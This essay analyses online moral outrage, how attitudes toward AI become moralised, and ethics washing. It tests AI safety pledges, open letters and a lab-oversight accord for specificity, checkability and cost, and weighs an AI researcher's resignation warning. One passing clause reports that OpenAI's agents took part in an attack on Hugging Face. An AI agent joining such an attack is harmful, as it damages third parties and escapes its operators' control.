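Sharing a message spreads it and also rewards the person who wrote it. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin, Doan and Crockett, 2021) used software to identify outrage in 12.7 million messages from 7,331 Twitter users. Users who received more likes and shares than usual for an outraged message expressed more outrage afterwards. The change was small. If the feedback doubled, outrage rose by 2 to 3 percent the next day. The researchers also ran two experiments, with 240 participants in all, on a simulated social network. These are better evidence that likes cause people to express more outrage, because the researchers controlled the rewards.

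People also copied those around them. In politically extreme networks, where outrage was already common, users responded less to likes, presumably because they could see what was expected without learning it by trial and error.

A programmer might write ten careful posts about AI regulation and get four likes for each. If her eleventh calls a company's executives murderers and a thousand people share it, she may find that angry posts come to mind more easily, without ever deciding to become angrier. If someone accused her of performing, she could honestly deny it. This kind of reinforcement can make a sincere person sound like a grandstander, which is another reason to be careful about inferring motives from tone.

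Her readers may then misjudge how angry she is. For *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs about intergroup hostility* (2023), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues contacted Twitter users soon after they had posted about politics and asked how outraged they had felt. Other people then read the posts and estimated the writers' outrage. Readers saw more outrage than the writers reported, and those who relied most on social media for political news overestimated it most. In follow-up experiments, people who saw a feed full of posts whose outrage others had overestimated thought that the whole network was more hostile and that outrage was more acceptable there. If users also copy what they take to be normal, they could start expressing more outrage themselves, which would help make the network as hostile as they believed it was.

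None of these researchers studied posts about AI, and Twitter has since changed its owner, name and way of ranking posts. Reward and imitation also operate on other websites, but the size of their effects might differ.

Audiences can also discourage moderation. RMF24's *To nie jest kraj dla umiarkowanych wyborców*, a Polish news report whose title means "This is no country for moderate voters", describes five online experiments with more than 3,200 Americans. In one, participants judged a proposal to allow abortion in the first three months of pregnancy. Those who wanted a total ban and those who wanted abortion to be fully legal both saw it as support for the other side. The reaction was strongest among people with extreme views who felt threatened by their opponents and thought of the dispute in moral terms. Something similar could happen to a person who wants AI companies to be licensed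 but opposes a pause. Campaigners for a pause might take her for an industry apologist, and accelerationists might call her a doomer.

### From preference to conviction

Psychologists study the third condition, thinking of a dispute in moral terms, as *moral conviction*, an attitude held as a matter of right and wrong. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) summarises the research. People experience their convictions as objectively true and as applying to everyone, unlike a taste for coffee. Researchers have linked conviction to intolerance of opposing views and resistance to majority opinion, but also to political and civic engagement. The same conviction may therefore bring someone to a public meeting and make her unwilling to listen there. Convictions can develop from ordinary preferences, as when someone who disliked meat comes to believe that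 eating it is wrong.

*When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* argues on evolutionary grounds that ethicists treat too many developments in AI as pressing moral problems. On its account, failing to notice a cheat harmed our ancestors more than wrongly suspecting an honest partner, so people evolved to see possible wrongdoing too readily. The paper combines this with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory that moral judgement usually begins with a quick intuition, which people then use reasoning to defend.

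Even if people are oversensitive in general, this doesn't show which of their worries are mistaken. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast will also go off in a fire. Someone has to examine a hiring program to find out whether a complaint about it is a false alarm. The theory would also apply to investors who feel indignant at the word "regulation", though the paper is about ethicists.

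### The moralisation study

The main attempt to test whether attitudes to AI have become moral convictions is *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint by the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues. It began with two studies and now includes four.

The first study examined news headlines from 2018 to 2024, 69,890 of them according to the researchers' summary in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026). It measured how much moral language the headlines about AI contained and compared the result with genetically modified organisms (GMOs) and vaccines, two technologies that many people have opposed on moral grounds for decades. In the preprint, AI is at a comparable level, while in the summary it ranks above both. Moral language surged after major product launches, most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

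This shows how journalists wrote, not what their readers believed. A headline can use moral language because an artist is suing a company, or because an executive has promised to save lives. The comparison at least suggests that AI quickly reached the level of much older controversies.

The next three studies (2a, 2b and 3) surveyed representative samples of Americans about AI applications including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Opponents were a minority for every application, ranging from 6 to 44 percent. The researchers looked for three signs that an opponent's view was moral. *Consequence insensitivity* means she would still object if AI proved safe and beneficial. *Quantity insensitivity* means she thinks a little of the practice is as wrong as a lot. *Universalism* means she thinks it is wrong for everyone, whatever the local customs. Most opponents showed these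 signs. In an early version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, which covered four applications, most opponents of AI art, companionship and legal AI disregarded risks and benefits.

Most opponents of an application can still be a minority of Americans. If more than half of the opponents had moral objections, these objectors made up between 3 and 6 percent of Americans for the least opposed application, and between 22 and 44 percent for the most opposed.

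The researchers also found that a single latent factor, a hidden variable inferred from the correlations among answers, best explained the responses. Suppose each person has a general level of moral opposition to AI, which correlates 0.8 with their answers about art and 0.7 with their answers about legal tools. If nothing else connects the two sets of answers, they should correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. If one variable explains the correlations among all the applications in this way, the simplest model includes only that variable. The researchers concluded that people have a general moral feeling about AI and don't weigh the risks and benefits of each use separately.

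The statistics alone don't support such a strong conclusion. A factor model shows that the answers rise and fall together, but the researchers have to decide what the shared factor represents. It could be a moral feeling about AI, or it could be distrust of the few companies behind most AI products, which might be a well-informed opinion.

The single factor is compatible with large differences between applications. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) asked Americans about 100 uses of AI, whose average ratings ranged from highly unacceptable to fully acceptable. Five perceived qualities explained over 90 percent of that variation: risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability. Some people can be more hostile than average to every use, even though Americans as a whole find some uses much more acceptable than others. Similarly, the same pupils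 tend to do well in all their exams, even though some exams are harder. However, risk and benefit are among the five qualities, so practical considerations do seem to affect what people accept.

In their fourth study, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues returned to earlier participants after 75 and 573 days and gave them a task in which using AI would have benefited them. Another version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* specifies that the task was grading. People whose earlier moralisation score was one standard deviation higher used AI 42 percent less.

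This is the most persuasive part of the research because the participants gave something up to act on their views, which makes insincerity less likely, as with Ben's shares. They also did so in a research task, with no followers to impress, so the scale probably measures more than performance. But an attitude can come before a behaviour by 573 days without causing it. Someone who has long thought that AI grades essays badly would also score as an opponent and avoid using it, unless the researchers had separated her from people with purely moral objections.

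### Is an unmoved opponent irrational?

When the researchers asked people to explain their views, those who opposed AI on moral grounds mostly gave practical reasons. The summary in Marginal Revolution treats this as rationalisation. If someone offers three reasons for opposing AI and each fails under mild scrutiny, it says, "You're watching someone feel."

That may be true of some people. A colleague whose objection to AI shifts from water use to errors to the value of hard work, without ever conceding a point, probably didn't form their view for any of those reasons. But people can have several reasons at once, and they needn't abandon the rest when one is refuted. People with a principled objection may offer practical reasons because they expect listeners to dismiss anything else.

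The bigger difficulty is with the test itself. Someone who thinks it wrong to buy votes will still think so after learning that buyer and seller both gain. That isn't a failure to reason, because her objection was never about the benefits. Likewise, an illustrator may object that a company trained its image generator on her work without asking. Telling her that the generator is safe and that customers love it doesn't address her complaint, so if she says in a survey that these benefits wouldn't change her mind, she hasn't misunderstood the question. Some respondents may also have disbelieved the hypothetical and answered about AI as they know it.

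Opposition to autonomous weapons is a clear example of a principle that many thoughtful people hold. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey covering nine countries, asked whether machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, whether autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and whether their use is morally unacceptable. The researchers designed these questions to identify principled rejection, which they distinguish from opposition that depends on how well the weapons work or whether they protect civilians. They describe the two as different types of opposition and don't treat principled rejection as a defective form of the other.

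Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) replies to this objection in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* She accepts that moral opposition based on principle *could* be reasonable, but asks whether it actually is, given what people know about AI and about how moralisation works. Her co-author and supervisor, Michael Inzlicht, goes further. He thinks people should moralise as little as possible, and that when they do, their judgements should respond to evidence about consequences. He worries that if a principle is closed to such evidence, there is no way to refute a prejudice, citing the many societies in which most people have considered homosexuality an abomination.

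His worry is reasonable, but people can also revise a principle for reasons other than evidence about consequences. The illustrator might reconsider if someone asked why a human student may learn from her pictures without permission and a machine may not. Whether or not she had a good answer, she would be reasoning, and the survey questions about benefits don't measure this kind of openness. It can also be right to hold a principle regardless of the benefits of abandoning it, as abolitionists did when they were unmoved by figures on the productivity of slave plantations.

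Inzlicht has his own position in the wider dispute. In his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), he calls AI "normal technology" despite the "hype and doom". This doesn't count against the data, but it may influence which group's stubbornness seems to need explaining. The headline result is about opponents. An enthusiast who would support AI companions whatever harm they did would be just as insensitive to consequences, and it would be useful to know how many such enthusiasts there are.

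Oldemburgo de Mello wants critics fully involved in making policy, and she doesn't ask them to give up their moral views. She argues that critics who get their facts wrong are easy to ignore, because companies have money and lobbyists while critics have little power. This is good advice, though it goes beyond what her team measured. The fourth study recorded whether people used AI, not whether they would discuss it, and someone who refuses to use a chatbot could still be willing to argue with its makers.

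### What this means for arguments about catastrophe

The preprint covers everyday AI applications, and attitudes to these may have little to do with beliefs about existential risk. An engineer who fears extinction and demands a pause in AI development may use a coding agent all day. An illustrator who refuses to use AI may think that talk of extinction is free advertising for AI companies. On a scale of moral opposition to AI applications, the illustrator would probably score high and the engineer low. No published study appears to have measured grandstanding motives or moral conviction among people who argue about AI catastrophe, so any claim that "doomers" or accelerationists are especially prone to either is a guess.

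Researchers could fill part of this gap by asking both sides what finding would change their minds. The answers would be more revealing here than in a survey about AI art, because the usual arguments for and against a pause are about consequences. The illustrator can consistently ignore evidence that image generators are beneficial, since her objection was about consent. A campaigner who says AI must stop because it will probably kill everyone can't consistently ignore good evidence that it won't. Nor can an accelerationist who says a pause would cause deaths ignore good evidence that continuing would cause more.

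## How can a safety pledge or an open letter be told from a display?

A researcher can check whether a safety pledge or an open letter changes what anyone does. This is more practical than asking about motives. She can ask a single campaigner what would change his mind, but a company has thousands of employees with different motives, and it would be hard to interview everyone who signed an open letter. Critics of the technology industry have worked on how to tell whether such statements are displays since at least 2018, under the name "ethics washing".

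### Ethics washing and its opposite

To accuse someone of *ethics washing* is to say that they use ethical language to look responsible while avoiding rules or changes in behaviour. Harcourt (2026) points out in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* that the term is modelled on "greenwashing".

In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) argues that when policymakers agree that something must be done about technology, but not what, they turn to ethics because it is easier than regulation. He describes a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind was then in a scandal over obtaining the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis. She blamed the British government. She may have been sincere, and Wagner gives only his own account of the panel. But the claim "we are an ethical company"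 is so vague that even unlawful data sharing didn't seem to count against it.

Governments can do the same thing. In 2018 the European Commission promised ethics guidelines for AI based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wagner asks why it didn't simply enforce the Charter, since people can go to court over a fundamental right but not over a breach of voluntary guidelines. The EU passed a binding AI Act in 2024, so voluntary guidelines don't necessarily prevent a law, though this doesn't show that they helped bring one about.

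The opposite mistake is to assume that all ethical talk is a trick. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, calls this ethics bashing, in which people reduce moral philosophy to companies' ethics boards and self-regulation schemes and then dismiss both. Harcourt adds that criticising AI can also make critics look good, since it can distract people from their own responsibility for the values these systems have absorbed.

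### Four tests

Wagner proposes six minimum criteria for ethical frameworks. A framework's makers should consult the people affected, accept independent oversight, explain their decisions, justify their choice of values, leave legal rights intact, and say what happens when a commitment conflicts with the law. These criteria suit a company's code of ethics better than a one-sentence letter. They also leave out what a person or company gives up, which made Ben's resignation more informative than Ana's signature. Adding this and simplifying the six criteria gives four tests for both pledges and letters.

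If an AI company says that it takes safety extremely seriously, no conceivable event would prove the statement wrong. Suppose it instead promises to publish the results of its cyberattack tests at least 14 days before releasing a model. This promise is *specific*, because a supporter and an enemy of the company would agree on whether it had been kept. Outsiders can *check* it by comparing two dates, although they would need inside access to know whether the published results were complete. Keeping it could *cost* the company two weeks of sales to a rival, and the company may have to publish something embarrassing. If the company's contracts let customers leave without penalty when it publishes late, breaking the promise also has a *consequence*.

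The four tests estimate only how much a statement is likely to change conduct and how much a stranger should infer from it. They don't establish whether the statement is good policy or whether the people who signed it are honest.

Here they are applied to six prominent statements.

| Statement | Specific? | Can outsiders check? | Cost | Consequence of a breach | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
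| Pause letter, March 2023 | Yes: a six-month stop to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Partly, since training happens in private | Low to sign, high for a company to obey | None | No leading company had paused in response |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | No: it sets a priority without naming an action | No | Low | Nothing to breach | No action clearly counts as fulfilling it |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Partly: a ban, with broad conditions for lifting it | Partly, because people define superintelligence differently | Low for most signatories, high for companies | None | Politicians had proposed a ban but not passed one |
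| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Partly: government support for tools that could slow AI, with no details | Partly | Low for most, higher for some employees | None | Pacing was still a proposal |
| Evaluator pledges, September 2026 | Yes for access, less so for publication | Yes, through the evaluators | Moderate: secrecy and possible embarrassment | Public criticism | Six outside evaluators were working inside Anthropic |
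| White House accord, September 2026 | Partly, and more so after December's deadlines | Partly, through auditors | Low to moderate | No legal penalty | First deadlines due on 31 December |

### Letters that ask others to act

The pause letter was the most specific of the four letters, made the most immediate demand, and failed most clearly. But because it was specific, opponents could answer it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He considers the models of that period too weak to have taught researchers much about dangerous behaviour, and compares studying them for this purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A supporter of the letter could reply that the time might have gone into laws and institutions. A vaguer letter might never have exposed this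 disagreement about what a pause is for.

The extinction statement required so little that almost anyone who was worried could sign. The law professor Ryan Calo argues in Undark that executives sacrifice far less by warning of a hypothetical threat than by repairing the harm AI already does. He expected "mitigating" the risk to mean vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories. Calo thinks most of the signatories were sincere. He objects mainly to how little sacrifice signing involved, and the table supports him on that point.

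The superintelligence statement was more demanding, and the Center for AI Safety counts more than 50,000 signatories. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* lists Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and the Pope's AI adviser among the statement's supporters, and reports that the Democratic congressman Don Beyer endorsed it. Few of these people would lose anything if companies stopped building superintelligence, so their support shows little about what they would give up. The range of supporters is more informative, because people with such different politics are unlikely to have copied their opinions from one another.

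"Pacing the Frontier" came from people who had something to lose. It appeared on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 signatures from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and had 1,224 a day later. Fortune (2026) lists Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety among the signatories. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

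Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and considers its restraint a strength, because people could sign whether or not they thought it was time to slow down, and without endorsing any particular view of the danger. Nate Soares, whom he quotes, calls this "softpedaling". Soares's best example is the phrase "address emerging risks". He suspects that readers will think of today's badly behaved models, while the signatories mean machines that could replace humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the ambiguity is deliberate, but thinks fewer important people would have signed a blunter letter.

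Signing was riskier for some people than for others. One count divides the number of signatures from each company by its number of employees on LinkedIn, which gives 9.8 percent at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and DeepMind. Anthropic's staff may be more worried, or signing may be easier when the chief executive has signed too. Some people took a small risk with their own audiences. An OpenAI employee who posts as @viemccoy told his accelerationist followers that he knew they wouldn't like it, and promised to fight any attempt to pause forever. His signature is probably better evidence of his beliefs than the signature of someone whose friends all approved.

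### Letting outsiders in

As well as a warning, Amodei's September essay contained a commitment that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators continuing access, much like that of employees, so that they could verify its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that such people can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Elon Musk replied only "Dario is right", and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that he outlined no policy. Altman's promise can be tested and could fail, while Musk's reply commits him to nothing.

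A month later, the dispute was over the terms of outside evaluation. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. By 15 October, Anthropic had given six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models remained off limits.

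Publication rights matter most here, since an evaluator who isn't allowed to report a problem is little use to the public. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can say publicly that a redaction is unjustified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

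This is the strongest of the six statements because Anthropic gave up some secrecy, outsiders can see much of what it does, and it followed through within about a month. It still has two serious weaknesses. The companies choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator who wants more work has a reason to be gentle, and six people can't read everything. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, compares the six unfavourably with the teams of examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic has about one METR evaluator for every 930 employees, based on LinkedIn's figure of 5,567 employees. Krell calls the arrangement a pilot and suggests watching whether the number of evaluators grows as the models become more capable.

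On 29 September, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called a "constitution". The companies agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides neither a common auditor nor a single method of testing. Two companies could therefore both comply while running audits of very different quality.

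The accord that tech firms signed to police their own AI development has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The companies gave up little by signing it. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that they were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Trump had called fears about AI a hoax, so backing outside audits made him look somewhat inconsistent, but he did so shortly before an election. Eastland, in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, cites a poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who wanted stricter guardrails.

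The text at least leaves room for something stronger. In the wording reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the signatories say that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". After meeting administration officials on 3 December, they also made more specific commitments. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They said only that they "will aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee by the January date. Anyone can now check whether each company has named an auditor, though the consequence for a company that hasn't is embarrassment.

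### A pledge withdrawn

A company that both writes and judges its own safety commitment can also withdraw it. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and describes it as the first of its kind. More than 16 companies later committed to safety plans of their own. Anthropic's policy included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but Anthropic removed that pledge in February 2026.

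On paper the pledge demanded a large sacrifice, because pausing while rivals continued could have been ruinous. It did less well on the other tests. Anthropic had a large say in whether its own safeguards were adequate, and it could rewrite the policy instead of breaking it. A company gives up little by making such a promise until circumstances trigger it, and it can withdraw the promise before they do. But the pledge was specific enough for outsiders to notice that it had gone, whereas they could not have noticed if a company had stopped taking safety extremely seriously.

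The usual case for dropping such a promise is that one careful company can't slow an industry. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing belief among AI leaders that a slowdown may soon be necessary, but that no lab can risk slowing down alone. If a pause by Anthropic would only hand the lead to a less careful rival, it would sacrifice the company without making anyone safer. It is also more honest to delete a promise than to keep one that nobody intends to honour. Nine months after the removal, Amodei (2026) argued more broadly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first, the benefits are great, and he believes it can be built safely.

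A critic can answer that Anthropic already knew about its competitors in 2023. The promise mattered only because it would hold even when keeping it hurt the company, and people may have trusted Anthropic, or gone to work there, for that reason. On this view, the removal is also a reason to discount later pledges. Both arguments have force. Competition is a good reason never to have made an unconditional promise, but a weaker excuse for withdrawing one that others had relied on. Anthropic could have dealt with the competitive problem in advance by promising to pause whenever its main rivals did the same.

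Amodei now says that if Anthropic came to believe AI couldn't be built safely, "we would stop". This resembles the old pledge but does worse on the tests, because the condition is a belief inside the company and outsiders can't tell when it has been met.

He also says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz accepts part of this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a real short-term cost, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice. Only the first kind of case is evidence of commitment, and it is hard to identify without knowing what else the company could have done.

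### What a cheap letter can do

The four tests assume that a statement is supposed to bind someone. Its purpose may instead be to let people know what others think.

Something is *common knowledge* in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Engineers may wrongly think that hardly any of their colleagues would support a slowdown. Seeing the results of an anonymous survey would correct an engineer's mistake. A public letter does more, because she also learns that her colleagues have seen the same names, so she can raise the subject at lunch without wondering whether anyone will understand her. A letter can have this effect even if its signers give up almost nothing by signing.

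Employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter earlier in 2026 to show each other where they stood on government pressure to relax limits on military AI, which they opposed. They accused officials of making each company afraid that the others would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

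Whether common knowledge is enough depends on what each side would gain by cheating. Imagine two labs that must each choose to slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets 4. If both race, each gets 2. A lab that slows down alone gets 0. If a lab that races alone gets 3, each prefers to slow down as long as the other does, and the only obstacle is doubt about what the other will do. A lab that thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p* can expect 4*p* on average from slowing down and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing, so it should slow down when *p* is above two-thirds. A letter that raises its estimate from 50 to 80 percent would change its decision from racing to slowing down.

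Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5. This is a true prisoner's dilemma, because racing is better whatever the rival does. Even a lab certain of its rival's good intentions would still race. A letter can't solve this by spreading information, but an enforceable agreement could, for example by imposing a penalty of 2 on any lab that races while the other slows down. The penalty reduces the reward from 5 to 3, which turns the second situation into the first.

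If Axios is right to call the labs' position a prisoner's dilemma, the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" were right to ask for tools to pace the whole industry, which would presumably include ways to detect and discourage cheating. They also had a reason to go to the government, which can impose penalties that companies can't easily impose on one another.

There is some evidence that people learned something new from the letter. Mowshowitz inferred from the number of signatures that support was stronger than he had thought. Daniel Kokotajlo made his published probabilities for how governments and companies will handle AI more optimistic, largely because of the letter. But both men were already worried about AI, and neither runs a lab. The letter's effect on lab leaders is harder to see. Amodei linked to it in his September essay and took the essay's title from it. But he had signed the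 letter himself, and the two reasons he gives for changing his mind are the speed of recent progress and the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had discovered its agents' part in that attack about a week before the letter appeared, so a rise in support for pacing after the letter could easily be due to the attack.

Better evidence would come from surveys, before and after such a letter, that ask AI company employees for their own opinions and their estimates of their colleagues' opinions. If the letter worked as its defenders suppose, the estimates should become more accurate even where private opinions stay the same, and the people who had underestimated support the most should become more willing to speak. Among companies, the strongest sign of an effect would be conditional offers, such as a lab announcing that it will delay a training run if two named rivals delay theirs. If labs take only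 the steps they had already planned, the letter probably changed little.

A letter also creates common knowledge only about what it states. An engineer who read "Pacing the Frontier" learned that more than a thousand colleagues wanted the tools for a slowdown. She didn't learn how many of them feared extinction, because of the ambiguity that Soares dislikes. Readers of the May 2023 statement knew that its signatories feared extinction, but not what any of them would support doing about it.

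## When is it fair to question an opponent's motives?

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" did not say how many of them feared extinction. Six weeks later, on 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that those developing the technology "earnestly believe" it might kill everyone before the decade is over. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Within days, strangers were arguing about his scholarship, his shares and his friends as well as about AI.

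### What Coxon said and what he gave up

Coxon was 27 and had worked for about three years on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reproduces most of his thread, in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic had, but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He added that executives sounded calmer in the press than in private, and that none of this was a "marketing stunt".

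He was more careful in interviews. He told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, and that he feared a future system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. As Mills reports in *Scoop* (2026), he also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He expected that the pressure to race would later make it cut corners.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Other staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon said similar things, and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* collected their posts.

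Coxon left Anthropic after four months with no shares in the company, because employees' shares don't start to vest until they have stayed for six. He kept his shares in OpenAI. At Stanford on 9 November, the political scientist Rob Reich asked whether they undermined his credibility. Coxon agreed that they were "blood money" but said, "I like money, bro," according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* reports that a few days later he promised to give the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations, but didn't name any.

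Coxon's account of the publicity is less clear. When Bret Baier of Fox News asked whether he had worked with any third parties, he answered, "Not at all." RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) relays a report by the news site Pirate Wires, which obtained a 9 September email in which a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, tried to book an interview for him. Two people told Pirate Wires that the firm was working with him. Coxon told the Washington Post that he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it, though he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to help spread it. That could be true if the firm started working with him the day after he posted, but Baier's question was broader.

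### Five readings of one resignation

Hubinger took the warning as sincere and correct. Prospect reports that Senator Sanders agreed with Coxon's concerns and that Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable".

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI industry, thinks Coxon is sincere but mistaken. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepts that Coxon can tell the public what people inside the labs believe, but sees less reason to think those people understand how the world works outside their technical field. He thinks nobody in Coxon's camp has explained convincingly how a superintelligent machine, even one that wanted power, would kill every human.

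Others called the warnings hype. In *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026), Richard Seymour uses Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. If a machine could destroy humanity, investors may conclude that it is worth an enormous share of society's resources. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, but he criticizes the effect of their words. Marcus makes a similar criticism when he says that talk of doom has made the companies richer. Anthropic's stock market flotation in November, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, is consistent with this. But investors had many other reasons to buy, so the flotation shows at most that the warnings didn't frighten them away.

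Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, noticed left-leaning critics reflexively responding to insiders' warnings about AI by saying the insiders were just trying to scare people. He shares much of the critics' suspicion but thinks this response comes too easily to anyone who already distrusts the industry.

The charge of *regulatory capture* is that companies exaggerate the danger to get rules that only large companies can afford to follow. David Sacks accused Anthropic of this in 2025, while advising the White House. The charge fits Coxon badly, because he has suggested a temporary ban on improving models, which would hit Anthropic and OpenAI first.

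The charge of a profit motive is more serious when made against AI executives. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10 percent chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. He also points to a record of Dario Amodei discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before he worked in technology. This is good evidence that profit didn't cause Amodei's fear, but a frightened executive may also prefer regulation that suits his company. Anyone who suspects this can check whether a small competitor could afford to comply with the proposed rule, without having to determine what Amodei wants.

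The suggestion that Coxon was building a career has the least evidence to support it. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) asks what he stands to gain but doesn't identify anything. He did become famous, but he also told the Stanford audience that he wasn't sure he had been right to leave and might go back to a lab.

### Argument and testimony

An argument gives reasons that listeners can examine for themselves. If Coxon argues that a self-improving system would outrun its supervisors, his shares have no bearing on whether it would. His premises would support the conclusion equally well if someone without shares offered them. Seymour also offers an argument when he says that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, and a defender of Coxon would have to answer it even if Seymour hated every technology company.

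When someone gives testimony, listeners have to take their word for it. When Coxon says he has heard senior researchers express fear in private, nobody outside the room can check, so it matters whether he is honest, whether he was in a position to know, and what he gains by saying it. Much of the coverage confused testimony with forecasts. Journalists who treat insiders as authorities, a habit Bender criticises, mistake a forecast about humanity for a report of what someone has seen. RedState and Townhall made the reverse mistake and discussed Coxon's background as though it bore on the forecast.

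A *likelihood ratio* measures how much weight testimony deserves. It is the probability that someone would give a warning if the danger were real, divided by the probability that they would give it if the danger were not real. If those probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3, the ratio is 2, so the warning doubles the odds that the danger is real. A listener who thought the chance of real danger was 20 percent (odds of 1 to 4) should now think it is about 33 percent (odds of 1 to 2).

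Now suppose insiders who warn can expect fame or a well-paid job. More of them will speak up in either case, and the probabilities might rise to 0.8 and 0.7. The ratio falls to about 1.14, and the same listener should move only from 20 to about 22 percent. If a warning instead costs the insider a fortune, the probabilities might fall to 0.3 and 0.05. The ratio would then be 6, and one warning would move the listener from 20 to 60 percent. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often AI researchers would warn under either condition.

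This calculation applies even to honest people, because a reward can persuade someone who is unsure whether to speak, and the listener should still discount what she says. An honest warning is also weak evidence if the speaker can't judge the danger. If Marcus is right that lab researchers can't tell whether extinction is likely, they would be about as likely to warn in a safe world as in a dangerous one, and the ratio of those two probabilities would be close to 1 however much they gave up to speak.

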